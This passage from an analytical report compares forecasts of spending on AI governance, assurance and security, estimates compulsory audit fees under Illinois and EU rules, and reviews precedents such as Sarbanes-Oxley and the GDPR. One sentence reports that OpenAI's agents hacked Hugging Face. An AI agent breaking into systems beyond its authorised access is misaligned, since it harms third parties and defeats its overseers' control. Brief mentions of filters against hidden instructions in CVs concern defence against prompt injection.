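The percentage is striking, but using newer press releases can halve it. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026) reproduces a November table in which Gartner raised the total for 2026 to $2.746 trillion. If the numerator is August's $275 million, the share spent on AI governance falls to 0.01 per cent.

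The denominator also includes spending on many things that need no governance platform. Infrastructure such as servers, chips and devices made up 55 per cent of the total in May's forecast. An earlier forecast by Gartner (2025) included $393 billion for smartphones with generative AI in 2026, almost a fifth of its total for that year. The $492 million is 0.11 per cent of May's figure for AI software alone, $453 billion.

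Gartner's forecast also counts some of the same money twice. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner itself warns that the forecast covers the whole value chain, so it includes both a chip and the server that contains it.

On the other side of the ratio, governance platforms are a small part of what companies do to make AI safe. Tamar's subscription would count as spending on these platforms, but the €62,000 a year the company might pay someone to maintain its quality system would not. Nor would a developer's safety research or the $400,000 of computing that OpenAI gave the people investigating its agents.

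Spending on governance platforms is small compared with spending on AI as a whole. If customers spent ten times as much on these platforms, the increase would equal less than 0.2 per cent of AI spending. The ratio does not measure what share of AI budgets goes to safety. It also cannot establish whether companies spend too little, because that depends on how much harm another dollar would prevent.

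### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates differ mostly in what they count. Suppose Tamar makes the four purchases below in one year. The prices are invented, except the salary, which comes from the EU's 2021 cost study.

| Tamar's purchase | Cost | Governance platforms | Securing AI | AI assurance technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance platform | €10,000 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
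| Filter for instructions hidden in CVs | €15,000 | – | Counted | Counted |
| Outside bias audit | €20,000 | – | – | Counted |
| Employee who maintains the quality system | €62,000 | – | – | – |
| Total | €107,000 | €10,000 | €25,000 | €45,000 |

Gartner's two categories cover €10,000 and €25,000 of Tamar's spending, and Juniper's definition covers €45,000. All three figures are correct, and each is less than half of Tamar's total.

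Juniper's definition covers much more than these purchases. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who use it, list techniques for aligning AI with its developers' goals, tamper-proof enclosures for chips, software that monitors hardware temperature, and moderation services for AI-generated content. They say the category includes technologies that do not exist yet or are at an early stage. It is uncertain whether anyone will sell automated alignment research by 2030, or at what price, so this part of the estimate is closer to a venture capitalist's scenario than to a measurement.

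Even firms that use the word "governance" count different things. If Forrester's $15.8 billion results from six years of 30 per cent growth, the market was about $3.3 billion in 2024 and would be about $5.5 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is 11 times Gartner's February figure and 20 times its August one.

Forrester forecasts a smaller AI software market than Gartner does, but with much more governance software in it. The forecast for all AI software in Forrester's *Global Cybersecurity Spending To Exceed $300B By 2029* implies about $109 billion in 2026, whereas Gartner forecasts $453 billion. Forrester's higher governance estimate therefore doesn't simply reflect greater optimism about AI. Forrester expects tools for governing models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge, so it probably counts many products that Gartner excludes or puts in other categories.

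Large vendors make the market's boundary harder to draw. A report sold by GII on the AI governance market lists specialists such as Credo AI and Holistic AI next to Microsoft, Salesforce and Intel. Almost all of Credo AI's revenue presumably comes from AI governance, but an analyst has to guess how much of Microsoft's does. If Microsoft added an AI inventory to a package that customers already bought, one analyst might count none of the package's price as AI governance revenue and another might count a tenth.

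Estimates for security software can be misread in a similar way. Gartner's May forecast includes $51.3 billion for "AI cybersecurity" in 2026, 18 times the market for securing AI. Most of the larger figure is for security products that use AI to detect attacks on ordinary computer systems. Tarre (2026) explains in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* that Gartner uses "securing AI" only for tools that protect the AI itself.

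Gartner's and Forrester's governance forecasts cover software, whereas DSIT's count of British suppliers also includes advice and training. The British figure of £1.01 billion is about $1.35 billion at the exchange rate Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use. Juniper put the entire world market at $1.6 billion a year earlier, so comparing the two would give Britain an absurdly large share of more than four-fifths.

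The true mismatch is larger, because Juniper estimated revenue, while Frontier Economics, working for DSIT, estimated GVA, which is smaller than revenue. If British assurance firms had the same ratio of GVA to revenue as the whole British AI sector, about one to two, their revenue would be around £2 billion.

DSIT also found that Britain's assurance market was larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. Scaling up the British figure by Britain's share of world output would therefore exaggerate the world market. That share is roughly 3 per cent, which would give a global GVA of more than £30 billion, about 14 times the spending that Gartner expects on securing AI in 2026.

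Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculate that British companies could earn about £18 billion in 2030 if Britain captured 8.5 per cent of the market Juniper forecasts, the same share it had of the cyber security market in 2022. The British government later set an ambition of £18.8 billion, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is revenue in 2030 and the second is gross value added (GVA) in 2035. DSIT's paper values Britain's established cyber security assurance industry at nearly £4 billion, less than a quarter of the £18 billion.

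### Growth rates do much of the work

The forecasts also differ widely on growth. GII's report predicts that the AI governance market will grow from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $1.74 billion in 2030. Technavio's *AI Governance Tools Market Analysis, Size, and Forecast 2026-2030* (2026) predicts growth of 48.7 per cent a year from 2025.

Technavio's headline number, $6.98 billion, is easy to misread because it is the amount by which the market will grow. The size has to come from a calculation:

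size in 2025 = increase ÷ (1.487^5 − 1) = $6.98 billion ÷ 6.27 = $1.11 billion

The market would then reach about $8.1 billion in 2030. Technavio and GII start from almost the same value, in base years one year apart, but their final forecasts differ by a factor of nearly five.

| Estimate | Starting value | Annual growth | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GII's report on AI governance | $1.11 billion in 2024 | 7.6% | $1.74 billion |
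| Gartner, February 2026 | $492 million in 2026 | At least 19% (implied) | Over $1 billion |
| Forrester | $3.3 billion in 2024 (implied) | 30% | $15.8 billion |
| Technavio | $1.11 billion in 2025 (implied) | 48.7% | $8.1 billion (implied) |
| Juniper Ventures | $1.6 billion in 2023 | 109% (implied) | $276 billion |

Juniper's forecast requires the market to more than double every year for seven years. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner expects spending on securing AI to grow by 60.4 per cent a year between 2025 and 2030, a very fast rate for any industry. At that rate, Juniper's starting value would grow to about $44 billion in 2030, less than a sixth of what Juniper forecasts.

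Forecasters also disagree when they define the market similarly. Gartner expects spending on securing AI to reach $16.4 billion in 2030. BriefGlance's *AI Security Market to Hit $8B, Igniting New Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2026) reports a forecast by Dell'Oro Group, another research firm, of nearly $8 billion for "AI systems security". Gartner's figure is close to Forrester's $15.8 billion for governance software, but the similarity doesn't confirm either forecast, because most of the products Gartner counts are security tools.

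### How earlier forecasts have fared

The forecasts for 2030 are still untested, but an older one gives some idea of how reliable they may be. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Forrester (2022) predicted that spending on AI software would rise from $33 billion in 2021 to $64 billion in 2025. In a later forecast, Forrester put spending at $74.3 billion in 2024, already above its earlier prediction for 2025. At the later forecast's growth rate, spending would reach $90 billion in 2025, about 40 per cent above the original prediction. Some of the gap may come from a wider definition of AI software in the later forecast.

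Gartner has repeatedly raised its forecast of AI spending in 2026. The forecast was $2.02 trillion in September 2025 and $2.53 trillion in January 2026 (Gartner, 2026). The 25 per cent increase is misleading because Gartner added new categories between the two forecasts, and it warned clients against comparing them. By November the forecast had risen a further 9 per cent, to $2.746 trillion. In its November announcement, Gartner attributed higher infrastructure spending to faster-than-expected growth in the use of AI and to training that needs more computing.

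Gartner's figures give no evidence that forecasts of governance spending have also been too low, although DSIT's argument that demand for assurance rises with the use of AI would suggest it. Gartner's published figure for governance spending in 2026 fell from $492 million to $275 million while its figure for AI spending rose. Even if the fall is only a change of definition, it doesn't show that the governance forecasts were too low.

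Juniper's forecast of $276 billion by 2030 is harder to check, because nobody else measures the same collection of products. Steady growth from $1.6 billion to that figure would put the market at about $14.5 billion in 2026, five times Gartner's $2.8 billion for securing AI. Alignment technology, audits, watermarking and other products would have to account for the remaining $11.7 billion. If the whole market were instead close to Gartner's figure in 2026, spending would have to more than triple every year to reach Juniper's forecast.

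### A $20 billion estimate that nobody can trace

Many websites that sell market reports publish a headline number to attract buyers. Market Research Future's *Ai Trust Risk Security Management Market* values the market for AI trust, risk and security management at $20.29 billion in 2024. It cites its own analysis as the source, so readers have to check the figure against other evidence.

Other sellers of market reports give much lower estimates than Market Research Future. GlobeNewswire's *AI Trust, Risk and Security Management Trends Analysis and Growth Forecasts, 2025-2030* (2025), a press release for one such report, puts the AI trust, risk and security management market at $2.34 billion in 2024. Market Research Future's figure for that year is almost nine times as large. SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031* cites an estimate by a third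 firm, MarketsandMarkets, of $3.09 billion for 2026, which is less than a sixth of Market Research Future's figure for 2024.

A wider definition could explain some of this. Market Research Future's categories include encryption, authentication and threat detection, which companies were buying long before AI was a concern. But AI cybersecurity as a whole, including ordinary security products that use AI, was worth about $10.8 billion in 2024, judging by Gartner's figure for 2025 and the growth rate that Software Strategies Blog reports. The $20.29 billion estimate is nearly twice that, so it probably includes a good deal of security software that has little to do with AI.

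The two decimal places therefore do not mean that the figure is accurate. A government that used it to plan how many auditors to train, or an investor who used it to value a start-up, could not know what it measured.

Sellers can read one another's forecasts, so their agreement is only weak reassurance. New Market Pitch's *What is the latest update in the AI safety market?*, which promotes a slide deck for investors and entrepreneurs, forecasts an "AI safety market" of $13.4 billion in 2030 and $51.2 billion in 2036. It describes its annual growth rate of about 25 per cent as between the rates others forecast for governance and for general risk management. The 2036 figure extends that rate for another six years, with no slowdown as the market grows.

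Some sellers describe their research, but not always usefully. Another AI governance report offered by GII lists, for example, 36 per cent of interviewees as top executives and 21 per cent as being in Europe. These percentages don't show how many people the firm interviewed or how it turned their answers into a dollar estimate.

### Mistakes in repeating the numbers

Publications can also misreport sound estimates. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Britain's 524 suppliers have "estimated revenues of just over £1bn". That figure is their gross value added (GVA), so their revenue is probably much higher.

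An earlier post on Software Strategies Blog gives Gartner's figures for 2025 as $2.8 billion for securing AI and $49 billion for security products that use AI. These add up to roughly Gartner's 2026 total of $51.3 billion, while its 2025 total was only $25.9 billion, so the post almost certainly has the wrong year. The mistake nearly doubles the starting value of any forecast that relies on the post, because the market grows by 83 per cent in 12 months.

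Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Featured in the 2024 AI Assurance Technology Market Report*, credits Juniper's report to the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation. This error can make the forecast look more independent than it is, because Juniper is a fund that invests in the companies concerned.

### Which figure to use

The right choice depends on the question.

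| Question | Figure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How much will companies spend on AI governance platforms in 2026? | $275 million (Gartner, August) | February's release gave $492 million |
| How much will they spend on tools that protect and control AI? | $2.8 billion in 2026 (Gartner, August) | Nearly half falls under "other" |
| How much might they spend on governance software in a broad sense? | $15.8 billion by 2030 (Forrester) | Probably includes privacy and data tools |
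| How much does AI assurance contribute to the British economy? | £1.01 billion (DSIT) | Depends on how much of AI developers' work counts |
| How large could the market become if new safety technologies succeed? | $276 billion by 2030 (Juniper) | A scenario from an investor in the industry |

For governance platforms, August's figure is the better choice because it is newer and Gartner published it alongside those for neighbouring segments, which makes it clearer what the figure excludes. A forecast for 2030 should take its growth rate and starting value from the same source. Combining February's $492 million with August's 68 per cent growth rate would give nearly $4 billion, which Gartner did not predict for governance platforms in either release.

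None of these estimates separates out what companies pay independent auditors to examine AI. Gartner and Forrester count software, DSIT combines auditors with consultants and developers, and Juniper includes products that are not yet on sale. An estimate of audit revenue would have to start with the number of clients and the fees they pay. From 2027, Illinois will publish a list of large frontier developers, which will show how many clients there are for one compulsory audit, but auditors' fees may remain private.

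## How much of the spending regulation causes

AI laws and spending on AI assurance have both grown since 2021, but wider use of AI could explain the growth of both. To find a law's effect on spending, a forecaster has to compare what companies spend with what they would have spent without it.

Suppose a law requires Tamar to buy a €20,000 bias audit, and the supermarket had already insisted on a €15,000 one. All €20,000 is statutory demand, but the law causes only €5,000 of it. Regulation can also cause spending that no statute requires, for example if Tamar buys a €10,000 governance platform because it expects stricter rules later. Statutory demand can therefore be higher or lower than the spending that regulation causes. Its advantage is that a forecaster can estimate it from the text of the laws.

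### The size of the compulsory audit market

No government or research firm appears to have published an estimate of compulsory AI audit fees. The estimate here was calculated for this report, and several of its inputs are assumptions. It covers the yearly Illinois audits and the EU assessments that only a notified body can carry out.

For Illinois, the number of clients is small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists 11 companies with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver. Some probably fall below the Illinois thresholds for revenue or computing. The low case counts five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the high case counts 15, including foreign companies and newcomers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that developers release their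 models nationwide, so they cannot easily escape the law by avoiding one state.

The EU's Digital Services Act, another audit law for very large technology companies, has also created few clients for auditors. It requires outside audits of online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users, and its second audit cycle covered 23 platforms and search engines (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026).

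The price of an Illinois audit is much harder to estimate. One clue is the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, which took three researchers six days at the company's offices, or 18 person-days, plus time elsewhere. An Illinois auditor has to cover a whole safety framework and the company's internal controls. If each auditor costs $2,000 a day, $250,000 would pay for five auditors for five weeks, and $5 million would pay for ten auditors for a year.

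*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest" because it checks a developer against its own framework, which fits the lower price. The higher price would fit an audit that relies less on trusting the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with the auditor checking more of the company's statements at each higher level. They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second for the leading developers, but Illinois does not specify a level. At the highest levels, the auditor would try to rule out deliberate deception, which would cost far more.

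The price also depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied their access to a model's internal workings, the number of questions they could ask it and their own size. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra questions and computing helped more than extra access across 1,650 small models. Access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question.

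An auditor checking Tamar's software for bias could therefore make up for limited access by running more tests, at a higher cost, but an auditor looking for doctored evidence could not. These experiments used mostly small, artificial models and did not estimate the cost of replacing access with more tests, so they give a reason to expect a wide range of prices but do not help narrow that range.

The EU calculation starts from the Commission's 2021 cost study, whose two forecasts of AI spending imply about 18,600 and 39,000 new high-risk systems a year. The share of these that needs a notified body, 5 to 30 per cent, is an assumption. In the 2021 estimates, fees run from €3,000 for a brief document review to €18,200 for a full examination.

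| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: developers covered | 5 | 15 |
| Illinois: price of an audit | $250,000 | $5 million |
| **Illinois: yearly total** | **$1.25 million** | **$75 million** |
| EU: new high-risk systems a year | 18,600 | 39,000 |
| EU: share needing a notified body | 5% | 30% |
| EU: fee per system | €3,000 | €18,200 |
| **EU: yearly total** | **€2.8 million** | **€213 million** |
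| **Both, at an assumed $1.15 to the euro** | **$4.5 million** | **$320 million** |

The weakest input is the share of EU systems that need a notified body, because no published count supports any figure. In the high case, lowering that share from 30 to 15 per cent would remove about $122 million, more than the Illinois market. The number of systems comes from forecasts for 2025 that predate ChatGPT and could be far too low. The EU total also leaves out notified bodies' audits of quality management systems and their later checks.

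These totals are for a full year in which both sets of duties apply, which will be 2029 at the earliest. Both totals are zero for 2026. New York City's hiring law already requires audits, but employers have published too few to change the total much.

Even in the high case, compulsory audits could not account for markets as large as the published forecasts describe. The high case equals about 4 per cent of the $7.7 billion that Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI in 2028, 2 per cent of Forrester's 2030 forecast for governance software and 0.1 per cent of Juniper's for assurance technology. These percentages compare sizes and are not market shares.

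### Most compliance spending stays inside companies

Regulation could still cause much of the forecast spending if companies buy software and advice to meet duties they carry out themselves. The Commission's 2021 study estimated that the EU's high-risk requirements would cost €347 million to €726 million a year, well above the audit fees in either case. If a fifth of that went to outside suppliers (an assumed share, for illustration), they would earn €69 million to €145 million a year.

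California has made a similar calculation for a duty to assess the risks of processing personal information. According to *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the state estimated first-year costs of $89 million, $177 million or $354 million, depending on how many businesses the duty covers. The state valued the work at $56.40 an hour, the average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. The estimates include only staff time, so even the $354 million does not represent sales for software companies.

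California also expected costs to fall steeply after the first year. It averaged the three totals to get about $207 million, and assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30 per cent of that, or $31 million to $62 million. A supplier that hired for the first year's workload could lose most of that work in the second. Forecasts that apply a constant growth rate do not account for this drop.

### What buyers give as their reasons

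McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). McKinsey concludes that companies increasingly treat trustworthy AI as a way to create value rather than a compliance exercise, partly because the perceived influence of some regulatory frameworks has declined.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* casts doubt on this conclusion. The share of organisations naming the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as an influence on their AI practices fell from 65 to 60 per cent. But the share reporting no regulatory influence also fell, from 17 to 12 per cent, so a larger share reported some influence.

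That increase may not be real either. The 2025 results included two new entries, both voluntary, which were ISO/IEC 42001 (cited by 36 per cent) and NIST's risk framework (33 per cent). If the survey had not offered them as answers before, a company that followed NIST's framework and no AI law might have answered "none" in 2024 and "NIST" in 2025 without changing its practices.

The two reports are probably not independent evidence. The index says AI governance jobs grew 17 per cent in a year, a figure that IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes to a McKinsey survey. The two reports also give nearly the same figure for companies held back by gaps in knowledge.

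Surveys by companies with a commercial interest in AI governance give mixed results. Schellman found that 57 per cent of respondents thought good AI governance improved efficiency and 49 per cent thought it prepared them for new regulations. Respondents could evidently choose more than one benefit, so regulation may matter to many of the same companies that value efficiency. The answers also describe the benefits of governance, which may not be the reasons companies paid for it.

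In the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud Study Finds Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor*, 52 per cent of respondents named data exposure as their main AI security concern and 16 per cent named regulatory compliance. Google, which sells cloud security, commissioned the survey. Because the question was about security, the answers would tend to understate how much the law matters to a company's legal department, but they are still reasonable evidence about the people who buy security tools.

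British companies provide a partial comparison because Britain has no general AI law. *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* (Kelly, 2026) reports a KPMG survey in which 64 per cent of British organisations made a senior executive or the executive committee responsible for AI decisions, against 54 per cent elsewhere. KPMG linked this to growing use of AI agents, which 35 per cent of British organisations had adopted to a significant extent, up from 30 per cent early in the year. Britain's higher share suggests that AI laws are not the main reason for such arrangements. However, British companies that sell in the EU have to prepare for its rules, and KPMG sells governance advice.

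None of these surveys appears to have asked what companies would have bought without a particular law. A better survey would ask European companies which purchases they cancelled or delayed when the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems.

### Why defence buyers hire outsiders

Interviews can separate motives that a survey combines. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by Imperial College London, draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. The study found that policy requirements were one of several reasons for assurance. Buyers also wanted systems that gave them an advantage over adversaries, feared errors that could kill people, and doubted what AI vendors told them.

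Buyers listed different reasons for hiring an outside firm, and compliance was not among them. They lacked skilled staff, money or time, wanted independent tests, or thought an outside firm would be cheaper. A rule may therefore make an organisation test its AI, while a shortage of staff determines whether it hires an auditor to do the work.

A British intelligence organisation and the police are both heavily regulated, but only the police created much outside work, which supports this explanation. The intelligence organisation built its own assurance process early, when few outside suppliers existed, and still uses external tools only for specialised tasks. The police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

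Karner and colleagues also describe obstacles that a new duty would not remove. Classified data limits which firms can do the work, and much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence will not arrive until 2027. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common each motive is. A defence ministry also has reasons to test weapons that do not apply to a supermarket testing hiring software.

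### Large commitments before any law applies

Developers of advanced AI are already making larger commitments than the Illinois law is likely to require. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

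Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, more than twice the high estimate for all Illinois audits. The comparison is rough because Anthropic and Accenture have not said how much they will spend on evaluators' fees, salaries or computers. Adding their commitments could also count money twice if Accenture invests what Anthropic pays it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them as something "no one was forcing OpenAI to do", but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

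A year earlier, few developers had promised anything similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Cohere's commitments on external audit and third-party review at 25 per cent, and those of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at 10 per cent each. No audit law took effect between that assessment and the new agreements, so a legal duty cannot have directly caused them.

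Regulation may still have influenced the timing. Illinois enacted its audit duty in July 2026, and developers may want experience with auditors before 2028. They may also hope that voluntary audits will persuade Congress not to impose stricter ones. But OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the accord came two months later. With so few companies and so many events, nobody can isolate the effect of the Illinois law.

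The companies' own statements suggest that they do not see private payment as a lasting solution. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A compulsory audit would matter most for developers with no commercial reason to buy one. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritized selling to businesses and so has few customers to reassure. Suppose eight developers fall under the Illinois law and five would have bought equivalent audits anyway. The law then causes only three of the eight audits it requires. It might also stop the other five developers from cancelling their audits in a year when money is short or the results look bad.

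### Acquisitions of AI security companies

Established security companies have been buying AI security start-ups. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. The buyers presented these deals mainly as protection against attacks on AI systems and data leaks, and presented compliance, if at all, as a secondary benefit. This is consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which far more people worried about data than about regulators.

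An acquisition shows what the buyer expects its customers to want, but a press release may leave out some of the buyer's reasons. A filter that blocks hidden instructions in CVs could also help Tamar meet the EU's cybersecurity requirement, so regulation may explain part, but not all, of the price of such companies.

### Testing the effect with the EU's delay

If regulation drives spending, the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 should have reduced spending. A good test would compare the EU with somewhere the law did not change. Comparing EU spending before and after the postponement would not be enough, because AI use was growing quickly at the same time.

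As an invented example, suppose growth in spending on AI governance fell from 40 to 25 per cent in the EU after the delay, and from 40 to 35 per cent elsewhere. The fall of 5 percentage points elsewhere probably has nothing to do with the delay, so subtracting it from the EU's fall of 15 points leaves an effect of 10 points. The true effect could be larger, because American companies that sell in Europe might also have cut their spending because of the delay.

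There isn't enough data for a real test. No public source appears to track suppliers' revenue, funding, hiring or ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by region and month. The timing of the delay also makes a test harder, because the Commission proposed it in November 2025 and companies could have slowed their preparations then, eight months before the law changed.

The existing figures are easy to misuse. Gartner's published figure for 2026 governance spending fell between February and August, and the amendment that delayed high-risk duties came between those dates. The delay may have caused the drop, or Gartner may only have changed what it counted. In August, Gartner also forecast rapid growth in 2027, even though the delay had removed nearly all high-risk duties from that year.

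McKinsey conducted its survey within weeks of the Commission's proposal, so the decline in regulatory influence could reflect companies losing interest in the AI Act. However, the GDPR's influence also fell, although the EU had not postponed it. The 17 per cent growth in governance jobs came too early to show how employers reacted to the final amendment.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the price of an audit

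Older compliance markets have better data. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. Section 404 requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor report on those controls.

*SOX Section 404 Material Weakness Disclosures and Audit Fees* (Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) found that average audit fees at 660 manufacturers were 86 per cent higher in 2004, when the Section 404 requirement began, than in 2003. Other changes could have contributed to the increase. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares had more time to comply, which allowed a stronger test. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below that threshold and found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees.

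This is good evidence that a compulsory audit can cause spending. Regulators kept postponing the outside audit for the smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently, so an audit firm that had hired staff for those clients would never have received the compulsory work.

Section 404 is a poor analogy because it covered thousands of companies that already had to hire a financial auditor, who could extend an existing engagement. The Illinois law will cover perhaps a dozen developers, most of which had no regular AI safety auditor before 2026. AI auditors also lack a standard like the one a regulator wrote for financial auditors' new work.

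### The GDPR and spending that auditors never saw

Before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the privacy association IAPP and the accounting firm EY estimated that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion on complying, an average of nearly $16 million each. The law created a lot of work for privacy officers, lawyers and software vendors without requiring a general outside audit. Because the EU's rules on hiring software also let Tamar do the assessment itself, the GDPR is a closer comparison for them than Sarbanes-Oxley.

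Companies also complied with the GDPR by storing and processing less data. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared European companies with similar American ones and found that, two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing. A forecast of compliance spending that multiplied the amount of data stored before the GDPR by a compliance cost per unit would therefore have been too high. Tamar could similarly withdraw a high-risk feature instead of paying to make it conform.

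The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, while the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a limited set of systems. The GDPR's maximum fine is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, compared with 3 per cent for breaches of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The GDPR also took effect as scheduled in May 2018, the date companies had prepared for.

### A defence certificate that took five years to arrive

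The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Defense Department's scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive information. The department published the first version in January 2020 and announced a simpler one in November 2021, but did not begin writing the requirement into contracts until 10 November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment, and the department scheduled wider use of outside assessors for a year later.

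The department estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment at the scheme's middle level, and that each assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. Multiplying the two gives roughly $8 billion per three-year cycle, or $2.7 billion a year, including contractors' own time as well as assessors' fees. A forecaster who expected this spending in 2021 would have been right about the scheme's direction but would have overestimated its revenue for at least four years.

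Of the three precedents, CMMC is the closest to the EU's delay, since both involve certification duties that arrived late after a redesign. But contractors had to meet the underlying security requirements before certification began, so they could prepare using a detailed published standard. Tamar still lacks finished European standards for accuracy and data. The Defense Department is also the customer, and a contractor without the right certificate can lose eligibility for a contract. An AI developer that ignores the Illinois law risks only a fine and can keep selling its models.
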